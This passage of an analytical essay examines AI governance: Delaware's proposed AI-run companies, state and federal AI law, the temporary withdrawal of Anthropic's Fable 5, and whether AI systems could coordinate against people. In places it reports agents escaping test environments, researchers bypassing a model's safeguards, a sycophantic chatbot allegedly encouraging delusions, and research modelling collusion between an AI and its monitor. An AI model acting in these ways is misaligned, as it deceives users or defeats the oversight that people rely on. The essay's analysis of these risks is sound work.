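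This fits Olson's account of who takes part in politics. People who expect to gain from AI-run companies have spent months on the details, while most of those who might one day suffer losses don't know the proposal exists. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. Spotlight Delaware found no clear sign that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial, and lawyers in private practice have long helped to write Delaware's company law.

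### Critics and Congress

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House, thinks its protection for owners will encourage them to use riskier AI models. Fasken also objects that the threat of a lawsuit is only one restraint on a company. Human managers have consciences and can lose their jobs, reputations or liberty, but an AI agent faces none of those personal penalties.

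Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to remove it. She has a point, because AI agents already do business for ordinary companies, and an ordinary limited liability company already protects its owners from most of its debts. The draft adds safeguards that such a company lacks, including minimum capital and an official who can shut the company down. But it also protects owners from claims based on their relationship with the agent, which would narrow the grounds on which a victim could sue. The state could justify supervised tests without giving owners that protection.

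Other critics worry that AI agents will escape control. After incidents in which agents broke out of testing environments, state senator Stephanie Hansen told WHYY that humanity did not have a handle on the technology. Callahan answered that those environments were technical barriers, while Delaware's trial was a legal one. He compared the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. Yet applicants would have to swear that they could switch off their agents, so the legal safeguards would partly depend on technical ones.

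In late October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also feared that hidden interests could use state AI rules to lock out competitors. He criticised the secrecy around Norm Ai and demanded documents by 9 November, including internal AI chat logs, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Meyer remarked that Comer had written days before an election.

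Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, thinks the affair strengthens the argument for federal law to override state company law. Burns said that a federal override could end Delaware's business of registering companies. If an override cost the state all of its $2 billion a year, and the AIC law raised the chance of one by more than one percentage point, the expected loss would exceed the $20 million a year from 20,000 AICs.

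A credible threat of this kind could turn the states' prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Delaware would then prefer to hold back if Texas and Nevada did the same, because the extra fees would not be worth the risk of federal intervention. It might still go ahead if it expected Texas to move first, because by holding back it would lose companies and might face federal intervention anyway.

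The bill had not been introduced by the end of November 2026, and legislators do not return until January 2027. The state's AI Commission, the parent body of the committee behind the draft, still had questions about it in late October. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, so just over two-fifths of the members of either house could block it.

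### States that deny personhood to AI

Other states have moved in the opposite direction by barring legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee followed in 2026 with a law that passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March and that the bill was still advancing in April. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022.

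Some sponsors of these restrictions cite religious beliefs about human beings. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, a concern that Delaware's critics share. Restrictions can also spread from state to state. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its list of things that cannot be persons.

These votes are weak evidence that states can resist competition, however, because no large industry yet depends on AI systems being legal persons. A state that refuses to recognise them gives up no existing jobs or taxes. The same legislators might vote differently if thousands of AI-run companies were paying fees to a neighbouring state.

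A bar on personhood would probably not stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in Idaho. *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to "artificial intelligence", but in an AIC the legal person is the company, not the agent that manages it. American courts also generally apply the chartering state's law to a company's internal affairs, such as who may manage it, and to whether its owners must pay its debts. Tennessee's law is even less relevant, because it excludes AI from the term "natural person", which does not cover companies.

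Idaho's law protects the status of the kinds of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, so Idaho could counter that this protection does not cover AICs, which did not exist then. An Idaho court might therefore refuse to treat an AIC as a person, but it would have to explain why a new type of company counts as artificial intelligence.

Idaho would keep considerable power over what an AIC did there, whatever a court decided. States can usually require out-of-state companies to register before doing business there, and can hold them to local safety and consumer laws, though the US Constitution limits how far states may obstruct trade with each other. If several large states allowed AICs to register only when their owners guaranteed their debts, AICs would gain less from incorporating in Delaware. Each of those states could do this without Delaware's agreement.

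A bill pending in Ohio would deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Ohio could apply that rule much more easily to companies formed under its own law than to a Delaware company with customers in Ohio.

### What competition is good for

Competition between states does not always weaken rules. State legislatures enacted 131 or 150 AI bills in 2025, depending on the count, and many impose new duties on companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If one state requires developers to report safety incidents and another does not, Congress can compare the results before imposing either rule nationally.

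Delaware's trial could provide evidence of this kind. Nobody knows how often an AI-run company would break contracts, or whether its creditors would recover their money. A temporary trial that excludes consumers is a relatively low-risk way to find out. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but other states would be unable to verify much of it because most of the underlying records would be secret.

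Competition also helps people escape bad rules. For example, a state might forbid AI systems to prepare simple wills, mainly to protect its lawyers' incomes. If a neighbouring state allowed the service and it worked well, voters in the first state would have a good argument for changing the law. Under a single national rule, lawyers would have to persuade only one government, and voters would have no neighbouring state to compare with their own.

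This argument works best when the people who choose a jurisdiction also bear the consequences. A supplier who reads an AIC's disclosures can ask for payment in advance or refuse to deal with it, but someone whose data the AIC's agent leaks had no say in where the AIC was formed or how much capital it held. Competition gives Delaware a reason to satisfy owners and, to a lesser extent, their trading partners, but little reason to protect outsiders in Ohio. A sensible compromise might let states compete over how companies organise themselves while making owners pay for harm to outsiders everywhere.

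### One national rule

Congress could end the competition over AI rules by setting one rule for all the states, but that rule could be strict or weak. For example, three states might have AI laws that rate 2, 5 and 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how strict each state's rules would be under different federal laws.

| Federal law | Lax state | Middling state | Strict state |
|---|---|---|---|
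| None | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Ban on state AI rules, with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single weak standard | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Single strict standard | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Minimum standard, which states may exceed | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Both single standards stop states from undercutting each other, but the weak one also lowers protection in two of the three states. The minimum standard, often called a floor, raises protection in the lax state and lets the others have stricter rules. States would still compete above the floor, so a strict state could face pressure to relax its rules.

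Congress has considered several of these options. A budget bill in 2025 contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

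An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but federal pressure may have influenced some states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state may also have been responding to complaints that the old law was vague and hard to follow.

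The federal government intervened more directly in Utah. Fiefia's bill to make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee unanimously. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, which suggests that opposing the White House on AI did not badly hurt him with primary voters.

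AI companies and other technology firms mostly want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state laws are especially costly for small businesses. Some states, for instance, require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate largely assumes the benefit it is meant to demonstrate. In 2026, the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

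The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train very large AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require the larger developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. This provision mainly targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. Sacha Haworth, a campaigner against big technology companies, said an earlier draft by the same sponsors "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

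In November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill's requirements a minimum instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the change by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, it will not settle whether an AI agent may manage a Delaware company, because it regulates the developers of large models and leaves company law to the states.

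### Rivalry between countries

No legislature has authority over countries as Congress does over the states. Some of the competition between countries is commercial. In spring 2026, the European Union agreed to modify and simplify parts of its AI Act before most of the law took effect, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Fear of losing investment to America and China may have contributed, but governments also simplify laws because businesses find them hard to apply.

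Military rivalry is harder to escape than commercial rivalry because a country that falls far behind a hostile neighbour may lose a war, not just the income from an AI company. Even some politicians who worry about AI fear falling behind. Eric Buckson, a Republican state senator in Delaware, was alarmed when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told legislators that AI might stop obeying its programmers. Yet Buckson also worried that too much regulation would put the United States behind its competitors, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). A new group in Congress, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, wants to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership.

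Governments could adopt many restrictions on AI-based groups without giving a military rival any advantage, so this fear justifies less than the people who raise it sometimes suggest. A cap on compute might well weaken a country's armed forces, but requiring shops to have human managers or limiting what AI companies may spend on elections would not.

Military rivalry has not always outweighed commercial interests, either. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later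 halted its H200 shipments. Such sales might keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, so they don't prove that officials ignored the danger. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States must keep its entire lead over China.

The military contest would become an assurance game if each side came to prefer a joint limit to a lead of its own. That could happen if governments stopped trusting their own AI systems, since a lead in military AI is worth little to a government that doubts its weapons will follow orders. Each government would then be willing to hold back if it could see the other doing the same. A government that trusts its systems and expects to win has no such reason to stop, no matter how much it knows about its rival.

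## Does restriction become harder the longer AI systems are in use?

A government that waits for its rivals before imposing limits gives AI-based groups more time to grow, so a limit that is easy to impose in the first year could be very hard or impossible to impose in the fifteenth.

In the first year that a hospital uses AI to read scans, its radiologists might still check every result, and the hospital could drop the software within a day. Ten years later, it might employ half as many radiologists, fewer students might be training for the job, and the hospital might book patients expecting results within minutes. A ban would then lengthen waiting times, perhaps dangerously. By that time, lenders would also have financed the data centres that run the software, and its maker could afford lobbyists. Even if the software had not improved, withdrawing it would cost more and hurt more people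 than in the first year, and those people would have more money to spend on resisting.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are one of his examples. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission on motoring was especially worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time traffic jams and exhaust fumes became serious, people had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

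The dilemma gives a reason to wait as well as a reason to act early. People who want early limits on AI tend to stress that control gets harder, but early rules may target the wrong problem. A commission on cars acting on the best knowledge of its day would have regulated dust. A law written in 2016 to limit the dangers of AI might have dealt at length with self-driving cars and overlooked chatbots.

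Collingridge's recommendation for this problem was to make decisions that people can correct cheaply, which means favouring technologies whose faults show early and keeping alternatives available. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. The hospital could keep an alternative available by employing enough radiologists to take over from the software, but it would have to pay them every year and would benefit only if the software failed or a law banned it. A hospital that competes on price will be tempted to do without them.

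### How economy, culture and state affect one another

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

In their account, these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need both staff and customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out its orders, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than votes and boycotts do, but is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

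If AI systems come to do most of the work, this protection weakens. Households earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what households want. The state draws more of its revenue from AI profits and less from its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded largely by oil or similar income and can therefore give less attention to its population.

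Kulveit and colleagues argue that businesses can influence the state and public opinion, so the state may fail to correct the economy, and public opinion may fail to correct the state. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier laws and attitudes, and then earn more. The tobacco industry used its profits this way for decades.

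Attempts to fix the problem may also create a new one. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government supports everyone with a tax on AI companies. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state's goodwill, and the state depends on them much less. The government would also find it very hard to restrict AI companies, because doing so would cut its citizens' incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues still recommend limits, including human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and rivalry between countries adds to the pressure.

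The paper presents a chain of plausible mechanisms without measuring how strong any of them is. Its most extreme outcomes require AI to replace nearly all human labour, and nothing close to that has happened as of late 2026. Its historical parallels are also mixed. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The weaker claim, that companies use profits to defend the rules that make them profitable, requires no new theory and already applies to AI companies run by people.

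### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI-based groups produce 2% of an economy's output and grow by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%. The ratio of AI output to other output then grows by a factor of about 1.275 (1.30/1.02) each year. The AI share of total output reaches 10% after about 7 years, 25% after about 11.5 years and 50% after about 16 years.

Now suppose a law could halve the AI sector, but would sacrifice half the sector's share of total output. The table compares two assumptions about the benefit. In the first, the law prevents harm worth 5% of total output no matter when it passes. In the second, harm grows in proportion to the sector, and the law prevents $1.20 of harm for every dollar of output it sacrifices. All figures in the table are percentages of total output.

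| Year | AI share | Cost of halving the sector | Net gain if the benefit is fixed | Net gain if harm grows with the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | +4 | +0.2 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| 11.5 | 25 | 12.5 | −7.5 | +2.5 |
| 16 | 50 | 25 | −20 | +5 |

If the law's benefit is fixed, the law is worth passing only before year 7. But if harm grows with the sector and exceeds the cost, the law is worth passing at any date, and the gain increases with time. People who disagree about whether it will soon be too late to restrict AI may therefore be disagreeing about how fast the harm will grow.

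The deadline would come sooner if other businesses depended on AI. If every dollar of lost AI output also destroyed 50 cents of output in those businesses, the law with the fixed benefit would cost more than it gained once the AI share passed 6.7%, which happens in about year 5. But workers and electricity would eventually move to other uses, so the table probably overstates the lasting cost.

A restriction can also become more worthwhile and less likely to pass at the same time. In the last row, the law would bring benefits worth 30% of output and the sector would lose 25%, so society would be better off by 5%. But the sector would fight hard to avoid its loss, while the benefits would be spread over the whole population. This is the problem Olson described, with much larger sums at stake.

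Slowing the sector's growth early costs far less than shrinking the sector later. Limiting growth to 10% a year from the start would reduce output by about 0.4% in the first year, and the sector would reach the 10% share in year 22 instead of year 7. Introducing the same limit in year 7 would reduce output by about 2% in the limit's first year.

### What investors and lenders have at stake

By late 2026, the financial stake in AI was large enough to worry central banks. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to a US Federal Reserve report described in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). Such debt made up nearly a third of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

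Much of the commitment does not appear as debt on company balance sheets. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, and almost $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data centre developers, the vehicles that finance them and electricity companies. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, the Bank of England put the exposure of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, at more than $4 trillion. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and some of the exposure is to businesses that would survive without AI.

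Ordinary savers also have a stake in AI revenue. The ten largest holdings made up 40.6% of Vanguard's fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies in September 2026, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed’s List of Financial Risks* (2026). Much of that money is in technology companies, so a law that sharply cut AI revenue could cost a teacher who has never used a chatbot part of her pension, and politicians would have to explain that loss to her.

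However, investors and lenders have different interests. A bank that has lent money against an existing data centre mainly wants the borrower to keep paying. It might even welcome a limit on new data centres, because scarcity would raise the rent on the one it financed. A shareholder who paid a high price expecting rapid growth would probably oppose the same limit.

Large exposures can also make a boom fragile. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports the Bank's warning that trouble in one part of AI financing was increasingly likely to spread to another. A crash would leave AI companies with less to spend on politics and might make voters trust them less. But it could also lead a government to rescue the companies and then protect its investment.

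### Which changes could governments reverse?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. He is mainly concerned with AI that could cause a catastrophe, through human misuse or by acting for itself, so the political power of AI companies is only one part of his analysis.

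Barnett starts with a plan in which governments would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and inspect one another for compliance. He then identifies fifteen developments that could make the plan harder to carry out or impossible, sorts them into four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

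| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production | None |
| Training limits that stop working | None | Training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods of building or running AI |
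| Dangerous models | None | None | Their development; their release; the release of models that can run without people |
| Political obstacles | AI company influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Societal dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical change | None |

By these ratings, politics is the easiest of the four areas to recover. A legislature can turn against an industry it once favoured, but nobody can make people forget a more efficient algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, so a stolen or published copy would be much harder to contain than a training run.

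Any fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective as efficiency improves. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one after a little over eight years at the low estimate, or just over two years at the high estimate.

A reversible problem can still do permanent damage if it lasts long enough. Barnett's chart of how the fifteen developments interact shows company influence worsening societal dependence, which worsens the development and release of dangerous models. If AI companies delayed a law by five years and someone published a dangerous model in the fourth year, the model could not be recalled even after the companies lost their influence.

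The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early, starting with relatively cheap steps such as tracking chips. Someone who expects less danger from AI could accept every rating and still prefer to wait, because early limits might prevent medical advances as well as disasters.

His plan would also avoid much of the disruption of withdrawal, because people could keep using existing AI systems while governments restricted the training of new ones. The hospital would keep its software, and the radiologists would have more time to adapt. Investors who had paid for future growth would still object.

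### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 a US government order took one of the most advanced AI products off the market within a few hours. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

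The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find security flaws in software. Anthropic obeyed but objected that other companies' models could find the same flaws. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the restriction limited defenders while attackers could still use powerful models. These experts wanted access to a tool for their work and organised within days, which shows how users can become part of an AI-based interest group.

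In late June, the government let more than a hundred American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in return, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often, and promised officials early access to its most capable future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

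The quick return has several explanations. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Lutnick pointed to the steps Anthropic had taken. Bove observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the company also had a strong reason to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would dislike a product the government could switch off at will. In that respect, the growing financial stake in AI made a company more willing to accept supervision.

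The episode is strong evidence that a government can still restrict AI companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government could do so once users depend on the models. The models had been on sale for three days, so no hospital or bank had had time to rebuild its work around Fable, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. An order to withdraw every advanced model after five years of use would be a much harder test of a government's power.

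The ban lasted less than three weeks, but officials kept a say in what companies could release. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system whose rules the administration had not published.

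American export controls on encryption weakened as encryption became more useful. In Scientific American, a commentator named Swire compares the order with those controls in the early 1990s, when the government treated encryption products as munitions. The Clinton administration loosened many of the controls later in the decade. By then, businesses wanted encryption to protect online payments and messages.

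### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Customers sometimes resist when a company withdraws a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described the removal as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI tried again in early 2026, retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February after two weeks' notice. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time they failed to keep the model available in ChatGPT.

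The first protest shows how quickly users can become attached to a chatbot and how effectively they can pressure a company that wants to keep its subscribers. The second shows that attachment to one product can fade when a similar one is available. Most users switched to another OpenAI model, so their dependence on AI in general did not fall. A law that removed all such chatbots would leave users without a replacement, so it would probably meet far more resistance.

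GPT-4o also shows why harm and loyalty can grow together. The users who protested loved the model partly for its warm, agreeable manner, while families and other former users were suing OpenAI, alleging that the same manner had encouraged delusions and contributed to suicides.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, is a much longer test of whether a state can restrain a business it has come to depend on. By the late 1760s the Company controlled Bengal and paid the British government £400,000 a year. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population while the Company kept collecting taxes. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash during a banking crisis and asked the government for help.

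Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773. This looks like the entrenchment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since the government rescued a company it could not let fail. But the rescue gave Parliament leverage, which it used to limit the Company's dividends until the Company repaid the loan, create a governor-general with a council, and set up a supreme court in Calcutta.

The Company could still fight back. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed a bill to give control of the Company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, which passed the House of Commons but failed in the Lords after King George III let it be known that he would consider its supporters his enemies. The king then dismissed the government. A milder law in 1784 put the Company's rule under a government board but let the Company keep its trade and most of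 its power to appoint officials.

Later restrictions went further. The Company lost its monopoly on most trade with India in 1813, after a campaign by merchants and manufacturers who wanted to enter the market, and a law of 1833 made it give up trading altogether. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's rule in India to the Crown in 1858. Shareholders continued to receive dividends from Indian revenues until the 1870s.

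Parliament restricted the Company more in 1833 than in 1773, even though the Company ruled far more territory by then. One reason may be that its charter expired every twenty years for much of this period, so it needed a majority to keep its privileges. Most established industries only need to stop a majority from forming against them. The Company also had rich commercial rivals who gained from the restrictions and so had reason to fund the campaign.

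The East India Company's history is only modestly encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI-based groups. The Company ruled in India for another eighty-five years after its rescue, and was then replaced by another foreign ruler. People in Bengal, who had suffered most, had no vote in any of these decisions. AI companies today have no territory or army, which should make them easier to control, but their products spread much faster than an eighteenth-century trading company could.

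### When harm becomes visible

The opposing view is that use reveals harms, which build support for limits. If the hospital's software begins to miss tumours, patients will sue, insurers will raise their prices and the remaining radiologists will have a much stronger case for a rule that a doctor must check every scan. Barnett himself accepts that job losses or misuse of AI might offset public support for the technology. Legislators may also write better rules once they have seen what goes wrong, instead of having to guess as Collingridge's royal commission did.

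The United States restricted smoking even though tobacco companies had money, political allies, farmers who relied on them, and addicted customers. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% did in 2022, after decades of taxes, advertising bans, lawsuits and smoke-free laws. So the industry that Kulveit and colleagues cite as a successful manipulator of state and culture eventually lost much of its influence over both. AI companies may be harder to restrict than tobacco companies were, because hospitals and banks may come to need AI to do their work, and they never needed cigarettes.

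Concern about AI has risen along with its use. In the Federal Reserve's survey of financial contacts, the share naming AI as a risk to the financial system rose from 50% in spring 2026 to 87% in the autumn, though only 23 people answered the later survey. Schroeder notes that public worry about AI was also a central issue in the November elections.

This view is most plausible when people can see the harm and trace it to a cause, as with a missed tumour, which harms a particular patient at a particular time. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might have no identifiable victim or date, and like the failure Christiano describes, it could happen while people were growing richer. People might notice that officials had stopped listening to them without connecting this to the source of the state's revenue.

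Smoking took more than half a century to fall that far, whereas in the illustration above AI-based groups grow from 2% of the economy to half of it in 16 years. Governments can react much faster, as they did with the order against Fable, and a public scandal could still persuade them to break up an AI company or tax its profits. But if the scandal came from a dangerous model that had already been published, those measures would not remove the model. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

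## Can AI systems act together better than the people who would restrict them?

A dangerous model that nobody can recall would be a bigger problem if its copies could work together. Households, professions and governments often fail to act together, for the reasons Olson gave. AI systems that held resources and had goals of their own might cooperate more easily, and could then prevail over people who owned much more. No such group of AI systems exists as of late 2026. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments on AI agents whose goals researchers chose, so it applies only indirectly to AI systems with goals of their own.

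### Copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and copies that receive the same information tend to make similar choices, which might help them cooperate. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose an AI system plays against a copy of itself that makes the same choice with probability q. Cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q, so cooperating is better if q is above two thirds. Many decision theorists reject this calculation, arguing that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's and that defecting yields 1 more whatever the other copy does.

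Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when told they are playing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so the pair did best by contributing everything, while a selfish player would contribute nothing. In some games the researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent, and in others they told it, falsely, that it was playing itself.

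Models instructed to prioritise collective welfare contributed less when they thought they were facing themselves. GPT-4o's contribution fell by about 2.3 points out of 10. In some pairings, a model instructed to be selfish contributed more when it thought it was facing itself. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the instructions. These models, now more than a year old, showed no consistent tendency to cooperate with themselves.

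Similarity can also hurt coordination, because some tasks require agents to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, which gave the copies a way to diverge, and fell to 5.12 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Groups of another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. Copies might have similar trouble with the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players who both insist on their preferred rule reach no agreement.

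### Programs that can read each other

It is hard for a person to prove that he will keep a promise, but a computer program can disclose the exact rule it will follow. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to show how two players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both submit this one:

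*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the original program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on a court or on the players meeting again. He also proved that in any game, programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

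Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better pair. Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that search for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

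AI systems will usually know much less about each other than this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to programs with partial information, such as the fact that both come from the same model family. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information. The paper treats this cooperation as a model of collusion, for example between an AI system and another system meant to report its misbehaviour. If the paper is right, people could make such collusion less likely by limiting what AI systems can learn about one another.

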